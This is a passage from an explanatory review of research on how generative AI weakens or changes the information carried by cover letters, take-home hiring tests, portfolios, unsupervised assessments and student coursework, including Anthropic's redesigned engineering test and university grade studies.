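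Cui and colleagues looked at the real market in the months after the tool's launch and found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Average bids and winning bids, measured against each job's minimum budget, also stayed about the same.

The two papers mostly measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about how much damage AI did. The simulation removes the signal completely, so it should show a larger change than a market that has lost only part of the signal. Workers used the tool for only about 17% of letters after its launch, and the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by about half. Even in Galdin and Silbert's own data from 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was still worth more than half as many dollars as before.

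The simulation's largest effects are on which workers get jobs, and Cui and colleagues could not detect these because they had no measure of ability. They did look at total hiring, but in the simulation that changes by less than one percentage point. They suggest that hiring held steady because employers made up for the less informative letters by looking at work histories. This is possible, but steady hiring is not strong evidence for it, since the simulated total also holds nearly steady when employers have no new source of information.

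The papers also differ on how much employers can learn from reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation, country and arrival time together explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals used to signal. If so, relying more on reputation would recover little of the information employers lost. But this estimate comes from the same model they used to infer ability from effort, so it could be wrong if effort is a poor measure of ability.

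The results conflict more clearly on pay, which fell by 5% in the simulation but did not visibly change in the real market. Timing may explain part of this, because Cui and colleagues' data end five months after the launch, when many workers and employers may not yet have adjusted. In Galdin and Silbert's records, which run until July 2024, the average winning bid fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108. However, the average of all bids also fell, by about 4%, and each job had many more applicants, so this is weak evidence that the loss of the signal lowered pay.

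The job completion rate is the closest either paper comes to an overall measure of the quality of hires. In Galdin and Silbert's study, the rate after ChatGPT was 99% of the earlier rate, which gives little sign that hires got worse. The measure is crude, since workers can complete a job badly, and they may have used AI to do the job.

### Can evaluators still pick out the experts?

Freelancer.com's records can't show how good the rejected applicants were. The experiment in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* avoids this problem because the researchers already knew the writers' experience when they recruited them. In the spring and summer of 2023, 343 people wrote pitches and 801 others judged them, making 6,440 evaluations. About half of the writers posed as job applicants in data science or management consulting, and the rest pitched new businesses in retail or education.

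Each writer had experience in only one of the two fields but wrote pitches for both. They first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve their drafts. The evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the field. Each typically read eight pitches, knew which ones were written with ChatGPT's help, and estimated the probability that each pitch's writer had experience in the field.

ChatGPT made the language much more sophisticated but raised the average quality rating only slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5. It also made the ratings vary less. Evaluators put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, so they did not take the better writing as a sign of more expertise overall. About 50% of the writers were actually experts.

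However, evaluators found it harder to tell which writers were the experts. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports that screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, but this range combines different measures, and not all of the results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. In the table, p is the probability that an evaluator gave.

| Measure | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Was the increase significant? |
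|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's uncertainty, p(1 − p) | 0.17 | 0.18 | Yes, about 4% |
| Squared gap between p and the truth | 0.30 | 0.31 | No |
| Logarithm of that squared gap | −1.99 | −1.90 | Yes, about 9%, but just short of the usual 5% threshold with full controls |

The first measure shows how unsure evaluators were, whether or not they were right. It is highest when p is 50% and falls as p approaches 0% or 100%. The second is the ordinary measure of error, which hardly changed. Taking logarithms gives more weight to changes in small errors, so a good guess that becomes slightly worse has a large effect on the result.

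The distribution of guesses helps explain the difference. With ChatGPT, the share of guesses in the range closest to the truth fell from 22% to 19%, but the share in the range furthest from the truth also fell slightly, from 17% to 16%. Evaluators became more cautious, so they made fewer confident correct guesses but also fewer confident mistakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI makes evaluators less certain than that it makes their average error much larger.

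Even without ChatGPT, evaluators were inaccurate, so they also had little accuracy to lose. Their average squared error was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every writer a 50% chance of being an expert. Across the whole experiment, when they thought a writer was more than 80% likely to be an expert, they were right only 54% of the time. Of the writers they considered least likely to be experts, 44% were experts. Their guesses contained some information, but the evaluators were much too confident in them.

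Evaluators seem to have noticed that the pitches were less useful. They were willing to pay about $39 for further evidence, such as a background check on a job applicant or market research on a business idea, when the writer had ChatGPT, and about $37 when the writer did not. The increase was 6% to 9%, depending on the estimation method.

On the logarithmic measure, errors rose by nearly a fifth for writers from English-speaking countries but fell by about a sixth for writers from other countries, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea. In this second group, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did. The difference in errors fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because it was statistically significant on that measure but not on evaluators' uncertainty.

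The experiment has other limits. Every pitch written with ChatGPT was also a second draft, so some of the changes may have come from the second attempt. The writers were paid research participants rather than people seeking a real job or investment, and "expert" meant only that a writer had experience in the field. The evaluators also knew when a writer had used ChatGPT, which real employers usually don't, so the experiment leaves out any confusion from having to guess.

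### Better letters without more interviews

For *Labor market signals* (2026), Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues invited 137 students at two Dutch universities in the spring of 2024 to write a cover letter to one of four large firms (Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo). The students had an hour. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT and received a short guide to writing prompts, while the software blocked ChatGPT for the rest. Two recruiters from the chosen firm then judged each letter without knowing whether its writer had been allowed to use ChatGPT.

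ChatGPT raised the overall quality score by 0.22 standard deviations, a result significant only at the 10% level. The clearest gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs. The sections on experience and motivation did not improve significantly, even though most students had asked ChatGPT for help with them. The weakest letters' scores rose the most.

The recruiters were not significantly more likely to want to interview students who had used ChatGPT. Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain that an invitation was most strongly linked to the candidate's motivation and the clarity of the letter, and ChatGPT did not significantly improve either. A model can easily write a conventional opening, but a recruiter learns little from it about why this person wants this job.

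Letters written with ChatGPT contained 37% fewer language errors, but they used longer words and scored 12% lower on a standard measure of reading ease. These effects on clarity partly offset each other, and the recruiters did not find the letters significantly clearer overall.

The experiment had only 137 students, so it can't rule out a sizable effect on interviews. Its estimate is consistent with the odds of a higher interview rating falling by about a quarter, more than doubling, or anything in between. The students were also competing for feedback and prizes rather than a specific job, although recruiters could ask to contact the strongest candidates.

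The second experiment tested whether knowing about AI use changes how recruiters judge letters. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters judge some of the same letters. One group learned which letters the students had written with ChatGPT's help, and the other learned only that some students had used it. On average, knowing which letters involved ChatGPT did not change the ratings. But recruiters who knew that a student had written a very good letter without ChatGPT rated it more highly and were more willing to interview the student.

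Recruiters asked to guess whether a writer had used ChatGPT did no better than chance. This could hurt strong writers who write without AI, as it seems to have done on Freelancer.com.

### When writing help makes ability easier to see

Better writing can help evaluators as well as make their job harder. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) contrasts two views of a well-written résumé. On the "signaling view", good writing is evidence of ability, and employers lose that evidence when everyone gets help to write well. On the "clarity view", good writing makes the facts in the résumé easier to understand, so help with writing lets employers judge people more accurately.

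The two views differ on how satisfied employers should be after the hire. Employers who hire applicants who had writing help should be disappointed if the help hides a lack of ability, but at least as satisfied as before if it only makes real ability easier to see.

Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment on a large online labor market in June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Half of the 480,948 new jobseekers in the study, chosen at random, got a writing assistant while creating their profiles. The assistant marked errors in spelling, grammar and style and suggested corrections, but it could not write a résumé from a prompt.

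Jobseekers with the assistant were 8% more likely to find work in their first month, and those who did earned 10% more per hour. Wiles and colleagues attribute the higher pay to a change in who got hired. Employers rated these workers as highly as others, both privately and publicly, and were just as likely to rehire them. Since employers were paying them more, they should have been especially quick to notice a bad hire.

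This is strong evidence that better writing doesn't have to mislead employers. The experiment was very large, assigned the assistant at random and followed people into the job, which neither *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* nor *Labor market signals* did. However, ratings on such platforms tend to be generous, which makes disappointment harder to detect, and two of the three researchers consulted for the marketplace. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if everyone had the same help, because only half of the newcomers got it and some of their extra jobs may have come at the expense of other applicants.

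In the version published in 2025, Wiles and colleagues call writing "an imperfect signal of ability", so the two views are partly compatible. Writing can reveal something about a person and also make other facts about them easier to understand. Whether writing help does more good than harm therefore depends on what it replaces.

The evidence from Freelancer.com fits the signaling view, at least for tailoring. Tailored proposals predicted good work before ChatGPT but not afterwards, and employers gave them less weight. This is compatible with the résumé experiment, where the writing assistant corrected what jobseekers had written about themselves. Freelancer.com's tool instead wrote the tailored response to a job post, which had previously shown a worker's effort. Employers there had put no detectable value on general qualities such as clear English, so they might have lost little information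 if the tool had only corrected proposals.

Cui and colleagues found that workers submitted over 75% of the tool's drafts within a minute of clicking the button. But when a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44% for letters written with the tool. Workers may spend longer on the jobs that suit them best, so the extra editing may not have caused the offers. Even so, the result suggests that a letter can still carry useful information when someone adds to what the model wrote.

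The possible gain in clarity also depends on how badly an applicant wrote before. In the résumé experiment, only about a fifth of the jobseekers came from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or Australia, and the error rate without the assistant was 8.0%. Abbas Nejad and colleagues report a rate of 2.8% for the Dutch students who wrote without ChatGPT, all of whom had studied in English. Those students had fewer mistakes to correct, and ChatGPT's longer words may have reduced clarity as much as the corrections improved it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found better screening of writers from non-English-speaking countries, which also fits the clarity view if ChatGPT mainly helped experts in that group with their English.

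## Take-home tests, work samples and portfolios in hiring

Employers who distrust cover letters can ask to see work instead. In a work sample, a candidate performs a task taken from the job, such as repairing a faulty program. A take-home test is a work sample completed without supervision, and a portfolio is a collection of past work the candidate has chosen to show. Such work once required some of the ability the employer wanted, but AI can now do much of it. How much employers could lose depends on how well these methods predicted job performance before AI.

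### How well the methods worked before AI

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was the standard reference for many years. It pooled 85 years of research on 19 methods. Work samples had the highest validity, at 0.54, followed closely by tests of general cognitive ability and structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a fixed plan. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues published lower estimates for most methods. The last column of the table restates these estimates as probabilities for two random applicants.

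| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The estimate for cognitive tests fell because earlier reviewers had corrected too much for the narrow range of scores among people who get hired. The correction should be large when researchers test applicants and the employer then hires mostly high scorers. It should usually be small when they test existing employees, whom the employer chose in some other way. About 80% of the studies tested existing employees, but the earlier reviewers had applied the large correction to those too.

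Critics reply that the range can also be narrow among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues accept this only where the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using a method that correlated very strongly with the test. They think such cases are unlikely to be typical. A newer analysis of 113 studies, all from this century, puts the validity of cognitive tests even lower, at 0.23. One possible reason is that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams.

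Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to correct the figure for work samples for range restriction, so its drop has a different explanation, probably better data. In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth and colleagues (2005) re-examined the older studies to check, among other things, that the tests really were work samples.

These averages hide large differences between employers. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66, and for work samples from about 0.21 to 0.45. Neither review gives a separate figure for take-home tests or portfolios.

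### What lost validity costs

Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for the value of a selection method. The average performance of the people hired, relative to all applicants, equals the method's validity times the average test score of those hired, with performance and scores both measured in standard deviations.

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. With a test validity of 0.33, their job performance will average about 0.58 standard deviations above that of all applicants. If the validity fell to 0.15, that advantage would shrink to 0.26. An employer could get the same result with the original test by hiring the whole top half of applicants.

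According to Schmidt and Hunter, one standard deviation of performance in managerial and professional jobs equals about 48% of average output. On that basis, the hires in this example would produce about 28% more than the average applicant if chosen with the better test, and about 13% more if chosen with the worse one. The fall to 0.15 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how far the validity of take-home tests has fallen.

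### Three ways a test fails

A test can fail because too many candidates get the top score. If 40 of 100 candidates hand in perfect work and the employer has ten jobs to fill, the employer can't use the scores to choose among the 40. A harder test may separate them again, as long as it is harder even for people using AI.

Scores can also continue to vary widely but reflect the candidates' AI tools rather than their ability, as when one candidate pays for a better model or lets it run longer. The ranking still looks convincing, so the employer may not notice the change.

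The third problem arises when only some candidates use AI. Suppose that 30% do, that it adds two standard deviations to their scores, and that they are as able as other candidates on average. If the employer takes the top tenth, about 95% of those selected will be AI users, and a candidate who works unaided will have less than a 1% chance of being selected. If the test's original validity was 0.33, the hires will perform about 0.40 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.58 if nobody had used AI.

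Only some candidates use AI when applying for jobs. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,290 job candidates in late 2024, and 39% said they had used AI when applying. About 14% of all candidates had used it to generate text for a writing sample, and about 11% to answer assessment questions (36% and 29% of those who used AI). A rule against AI may make its use more uneven if only some candidates obey it.

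### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has given an unusually detailed account of a hiring test that failed. Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) describes three versions of a take-home test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster.

In late 2023 Anthropic was buying many more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, and needed more engineers who could program them well. A post on Twitter attracted more promising candidates than the company could interview. Hume spent two weeks designing a four-hour take-home test.

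The test used a simulated accelerator chip. Candidates received a program that ran one step at a time and had to rewrite it so that the chip did many things at once. Programs that needed fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time, scored better. Hume let candidates use AI, as they would at work, expecting that a long task would still leave them plenty to do themselves.

About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. One early candidate scored far above the rest and, soon after being hired, found a way around a software fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, with little experience on their résumés. These results suggest that the test worked, but Hume does not report how closely scores tracked job performance, and Anthropic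 could not observe how rejected candidates would have performed.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early version of the next model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost everyone who had kept to the four-hour limit. The test could still identify the best candidates. Anyone could submit the model's solution, so its score became the minimum, but this does little harm as long as the people an employer wants to hire can score higher.

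Hume used Opus 4 to find where in the problem the model began to struggle, and made that the starting point of a second version. Hume also shortened the test to two hours, because candidates had trouble finding a free half-day. This version lasted several months.

Then Hume tried an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It reached the passing score in under an hour and stopped at what looked like a hard limit in the chip's memory, where most people also stop. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way past the limit. After two hours it had matched the best two-hour result by a person, who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

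Anthropic's published results also show how a score can measure the tool rather than the candidate. Opus 4.5's solution took 1,790 cycles in a casual session, 1,579 after two hours in a setup that let it use more computing power, and 1,487 after eleven and a half hours. A candidate could have moved up the ranking by paying for more computing. As of January 2026, the best solution by a human with unlimited time was still well ahead of the model's, but an employer can't reasonably ask applicants to work without a time limit.

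Some colleagues proposed banning AI. Hume resisted, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because Anthropic's engineers work with AI every day. Others proposed requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin. But candidates typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared they would watch Claude work and try to catch up.

Hume's first attempt at a replacement used a hard problem from the job, which involved rearranging data on a chip without causing delays. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by reorganizing the whole calculation, which Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule this out. The model seemed stuck at first, but it solved the new version too when Hume gave it more time to reason. Engineers had struggled with similar problems for years, so the model had probably learned from many examples of their work.

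For the next attempt, Hume gave up on realism and wrote puzzles inspired by a series of programming games. Candidates must write the shortest possible program using a tiny, very restrictive set of instructions. Few people have programmed this way, so a model has few examples to learn from. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it, while colleagues with less practice than Hume could still outperform it. Candidates' early scores matched the quality of their past work well.

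That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the puzzles predict performance at Anthropic. Hume says the engineers' work now consists largely of difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying code that Claude has written, all of which are hard to test in two hours. Sackett and colleagues found that methods built around a particular job generally predict performance better than measures of general traits. Anthropic made its test less like the job to keep AI from destroying the test's validity, but that change may itself have reduced the validity somewhat.

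Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in publicizing how good Claude is at engineering. But it also published the original test, so outsiders can try it themselves.

### A team that dropped coding interviews

In a coding interview, a candidate solves a small programming problem while an interviewer watches. Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 that one team had stopped using these interviews. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), Rieseberg had found that they predicted job performance, though weakly, but thinks they reveal almost nothing now that Claude is good at such exercises.

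Rieseberg compared a small web-programming exercise to a quiz on assembly, a low-level language that most programmers no longer need to write. This is a different complaint from Hume's. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates not to use AI in live interviews unless the company allows it, so interviewers should be seeing the candidate's own ability. But an interview may measure a skill accurately and still predict performance poorly if AI now does that part of the job.

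The change covers only Rieseberg's team, so people applying elsewhere at Anthropic will probably still face a coding interview. It is based on one manager's experience rather than a comparison of interview scores with later performance. Rieseberg had not decided what would replace the interview.

Employers in general still test applicants. TechSpot also reports an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test as part of the initial application. Around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep applicants from using AI.

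### What AI can do on unsupervised tests

Many employers screen applicants with online tests taken at home. Before language models, cheating on a reasoning test meant finding someone clever who was willing to help. In *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) review earlier research and conclude that such cheating was too rare to do much damage. Average scores were only slightly higher without supervision.

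They then gave two commercial hiring tests to the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In the verbal test, the models read a passage and judged whether a statement about it was true. GPT-4 scored above the 90th percentile of human test takers, and the free GPT-3.5 scored at about the 60th. Both did very badly on the quantitative test, where they had to continue a series of numbers.

That weakness did not last. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did well on commercial tests for graduate jobs, including quantitative ones. Hickman said in Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025) that few if any unsupervised tests were likely to remain safe.

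Picture-based tests stayed hard for AI a little longer. In *How Well Do Multimodal Large Language Models Score on Visual Personnel Assessments*, Liu (2025) tested three models that can read images. They reached only the 50th percentile on a visual reasoning test, though that would still help a candidate who would have scored lower. On a visual personality test, they scored above the 98th percentile for conscientiousness, a trait most employers want.

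In a situational-judgment test, candidates say what they would do about a problem at work. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* compared people with five free chatbots on a test of twelve such situations. The answer key drew on ratings from 109 experts and was not public, so the chatbots could not have found the answers online.

AI does not do well on every test. Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, gave 12 models a personality questionnaire for software engineers and compared their answers with the company's preferred answers. The correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 for most models, including GPT-5-chat (0.36). The models tended to agree with anything that sounded admirable, whereas the company wanted only weak agreement, or none, with statements about longing for success or being very curious. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came much closer,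 at 0.78. Fu and Shi used a single questionnaire and ran each model once, so the result mainly shows that a test is harder to fake when the preferred answers aren't obvious.

### What happened to applicants' scores

Despite these results, applicants' scores hardly changed after ChatGPT's release. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, examined large samples of real applicants who took two cognitive tests and a personality test before or after the release, and found changes close to zero, some of them increases and others decreases.

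Harwood, Roulin and Iqbal (2024), in *Anything you can do, I can do*, found much the same among 107,805 people who took a situational-judgment test for admission to professional programs. In a separate experiment with 138 participants, those told to use ChatGPT on a practice test scored only slightly higher than the others. A person using a chatbot may ignore its advice or ask it the wrong question, so a model's own score is a poor estimate of how much it will help applicants.

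Many applicants may also have used no AI at all. *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had just taken a real hiring test. In the third quarter of 2024, fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants reported using AI alone, though up to 19% reported using it together with tools like search engines. According to HR Reporter's *What's an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?*, more than 23% admitted to using AI a year later, but only about 10% did if they had first read a warning that it was forbidden and that the employer might review their answers. Applicants have a reason to underreport, especially after such a warning.

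Reported AI use was not systematically related to how well applicants' results fitted the job. Many said they used AI for help with difficult questions or confusing instructions. If AI mostly helped people who were struggling, its users could have benefited and still scored no higher than everyone else.

A stable average score can also hide large changes in who ranks at the top. Suppose that only 3% of applicants use AI but gain two standard deviations each. The average rises by just 0.06 standard deviations, which researchers would probably call negligible, yet those applicants take more than a fifth of the places in the top tenth. This could seriously mislead employers who hire from the very top, though employers who use the test only to reject the weakest applicants would barely notice. The evidence from real applicants makes mass cheating in the early years unlikely, but it can't rule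 out this kind of damage.

### Portfolios

Like a tailored proposal, a portfolio of public code, designs or articles used to be evidence of effort, skill and interest. What candidates chose to include also revealed something about their taste. But unlike a test result, a portfolio contains only what the candidate wants an employer to see, and employers could never be sure how much help the candidate had received.

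AI weakens the evidence of effort and skill most directly. Rieseberg gives the example of a pair of recent hires at Anthropic who needed only a weekend to give Claude Code a graphical interface that worked. A project like that once suggested months of practice. It can still show that someone noticed a need and knew what a good solution would look like. For now, Rieseberg looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. These qualities may well matter more when building takes little effort, but they are harder to judge consistently than whether a program runs.

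There is little hard evidence on portfolios. They are not among the 19 methods in Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review or in the main table of Sackett and colleagues. In the most similar method in the 1998 review, applicants describe past achievements relevant to the job and trained evaluators score them. Its validity was 0.45, compared with 0.11 for awarding points for training and experience. This suggests that past achievements can be informative when evaluators assess them systematically, but most employers who browse a portfolio do not assess it that way. The estimate also comes from a time when applicants worked without AI.

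The date of a portfolio piece may now matter as much as its quality. An employer can be fairly confident that a language model did not write a program published in 2019, but someone who started programming in 2024 has no work that old to show. Relying on older work would therefore favor experienced people, whereas Anthropic's original take-home test had helped the company find good engineers who had no record to show.

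Employers could give more weight to work someone else has checked, such as a design a client paid for or code a project's maintainers accepted. That moves the problem to those reviewers, who may now receive far more contributions than they can check.

### Why nobody has measured validity again

The studies of unsupervised tests report how well AI models score, how many applicants use them and whether average scores have changed, but not whether applicants' scores still predict job performance. Hickman and colleagues called for research on this in 2024, but the published validity estimates for work samples and cognitive tests date from before AI use became common.

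Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare AI to a coach and set out three scenarios for its effect on average scores and validity. Some of these could benefit employers as well as applicants. If a model explains a confusing instruction, for example, the score may depend less on understanding the instruction and more on the ability the test is meant to measure. Mirowska, in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long-Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, replies that employers have to plan for applicants' use of AI and decide what they want to assess, because otherwise that use may undermine their predictions.

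Settling the question would take a long time, because researchers would have to test applicants, wait for the employer to hire some of them, and then wait until managers could judge their work. The second version of Anthropic's test became obsolete within months, so a study of it might have produced an accurate estimate only after the test had stopped working.

The quicker way to validate a test is to give it to existing employees, as about 80% of the older studies did. But employees already have the job, so they gain little by cheating. Sackett and colleagues list this difference in incentives as one reason validity may vary between studies, and AI makes it much more important. A take-home test could predict performance very well among employees who did it honestly, yet be almost useless for judging applicants who had a model do it.

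## Essays, coursework and written exams

Unlike an employer's take-home test, an essay is also meant to help its writer learn. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a study of a Norwegian university course, describes universities as both teaching students and certifying their competence. According to *What's Old Is New* (2026), homework measured learning and also made students struggle productively and persist outside class.

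Written work helps students learn and helps teachers assess them, and AI can damage either function without the other. A student who has a model write ungraded practice essays and then sits a supervised exam will probably learn less, but the exam grade will still reflect that. A student who already knows the subject and has a model write the coursework misses out on less learning, but the teacher can no longer rely on the mark.

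Students can learn more while their essays become less informative about what they learned. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Those who used AI then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. But their essays were hardly better than the other students', so a teacher who saw only the essays would have missed the extra learning.

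### How a grade loses information

Suppose that 60% of a class understands a topic, and that 70% of the students who understand it earn an A on their essay, as do 10% of those who don't. A teacher who sees an A can then be 91% sure that the student understands the topic.

Now suppose that a model can write an essay with a 70% chance of an A for anyone who asks, and that half of the students who don't understand the topic use it. The teacher's confidence that a student with an A understands the topic should fall to 72%. If all of the students who don't understand use it, that confidence should fall to 60%, the same as without reading the essay.

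The share of A grades also rises in this example, from 46% to 70%. A teacher could lower it again by marking more strictly, but the remaining As would be no more informative if the stricter standard affected both groups equally. So stable grades are weak evidence that grades are as informative as they were.

### The University of Reading test

In summer 2023, researchers at the University of Reading in England submitted AI-written answers to their own university's exams. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how they set up accounts for 33 invented psychology students and submitted 63 exam scripts in five modules, alongside 1,134 from real students. Students took these exams at home. Some exams asked for four short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay.

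The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a one-sentence instruction about length and references. They removed any reference lists and otherwise submitted the text unedited. The markers did not know about the study.

Markers raised concerns about only four of the 63 scripts, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four reports mentioned AI. All four scripts were short-answer, and nobody questioned any of the 17 essays, although the essay system checked for copied text.

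The undetected AI scripts scored on average about five points out of 100 above the real ones, or roughly half a degree class. Only 16% of real scripts beat the typical AI script in the same module. The exception was the final-year module, where the AI scripts scored near the bottom of the range, but there were only three of them. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its poor results there are weak evidence of how current models would do.

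Real students could have used AI too, so the study did not compare AI with students known to be unaided. It also can't show how many students cheated. But it did show that someone with no knowledge of psychology could have used AI to pass these exams, usually with a good grade.

### Did grades rise?

Several studies have compared how grades changed after ChatGPT's release in courses where AI could do much of the graded work and courses where it could do little. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a Texas university and estimated that AI raised the share of A grades by 13 percentage points more in a course where every task involved writing or coding than in a course where none did. In the average course, about 24% of tasks involved writing or coding, which implies a rise of about 3 points. The actual share of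 As rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

The rise was concentrated in courses where take-home work counted for more than 30% of the grade. Chirikov found almost no effect on the share of As in the other courses. If AI had mainly helped students learn, grades should have risen in exam-based courses too.

Hausman and Weisburd's *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* also found that grades at an Israeli university rose in courses where students could more easily use AI. Weaker students gained the most, which pushed grades closer together.

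Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found less change at a public university in the American Midwest. They compared courses by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work in 2019. They estimated the gain in a fully unsupervised course, relative to a fully supervised one, as 0.01 points on a four-point scale if the pandemic's effects on grades had faded by 2023, and 0.07 points if they persisted. The data rule out an average gain above 0.11 points, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B.

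The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put the estimates on a common scale and found that their own were generally smaller, but that most of the differences were not statistically significant. Their syllabus archive left out some large programs, including computer science and business. AI has probably raised grades a little in some courses that rely on unsupervised work, but the average rise is small.

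### Does coursework still predict exam results?

A more direct test is whether students who do well unsupervised also do well under supervision, and even before modern AI they often didn't. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite two earlier estimates of the correlation between unsupervised and supervised scores, 0.58 and 0.59. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two students scored higher on the unsupervised test would also score higher on the supervised one about 70% of the time.

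Topaz and Bahl analyze a much weaker link between take-home and supervised exam scores in an economics class at Brown University in spring 2026. The professor, Roberto Serrano, gave a take-home midterm, and the class of 86 averaged 96 out of 100. Serrano then announced a supervised final, after which 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final. The correlation between their two scores was 0.06, so midterm scores barely predicted who would do well on the final.

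Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Others blamed nerves or a harder exam, but either would have left most students in roughly the same order. Topaz and Bahl calculate that the correlation should then have been about 0.4 to 0.7. Widespread use of AI could explain the result, but so could a final that tested very different knowledge. The scores also don't show which students, if any, cheated.

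The comparison from the Norwegian course is larger, covering 1,066 students over five years. In 2025 the course replaced its take-home written exam with a supervised, closed-book one. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the failure rate rose to 18.4%, from between 3% and 6% before, while the share of top grades hardly changed. This suggests that weak students had been passing the take-home exam. But failure rates were just as low in 2021 and 2022, when few if any students could have used ChatGPT, so much of the increase may come from losing books, notes and time rather than AI.

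Evidence from schools is more worrying because it suggests that AI can damage both learning and certification. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county. About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their monthly closed-book exam scores were 20% lower than the average before AI use. The time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

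About four fifths of the AI users finished their homework so fast, and with such good marks, that they were probably having AI do it. Exam scores fell only a little among those who spent as long on homework as non-users. The overall fall in exam scores is extraordinarily large for an education study, and the dates when students started using AI are self-reported, so the exact size is somewhat uncertain. Still, homework marks rose while exam scores fell, so a high homework mark could now be a sign of weaker knowledge.

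In a programming course at Purdue University, staff built software to look for signs of AI use in homework, such as techniques the course had not taught and large blocks of code that appeared all at once. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, report that these signs were almost unrelated to exam scores in 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 the correlation was −0.54. Struggling students may be more likely to use AI, so the correlation doesn't show that AI use caused the lower scores.

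*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) reports a correlation between homework and exam scores of about 0.50 in business calculus, 0.19 to 0.29 in a more advanced calculus course, and −0.18 in one linear algebra class. These figures come from different courses, and the correlation may always have been weaker in the advanced ones.

Other evidence suggests that course grades still carry information. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues examined how closely grades correlated with students' earlier scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college admission tests. The correlation did not weaken detectably more in courses with more unsupervised work. However, a final grade usually combines coursework with exams, and an admission test measures what students could do before the course rather than what they learned in it. Essay marks could therefore lose much of their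 meaning without this check detecting it.

### Admissions essays

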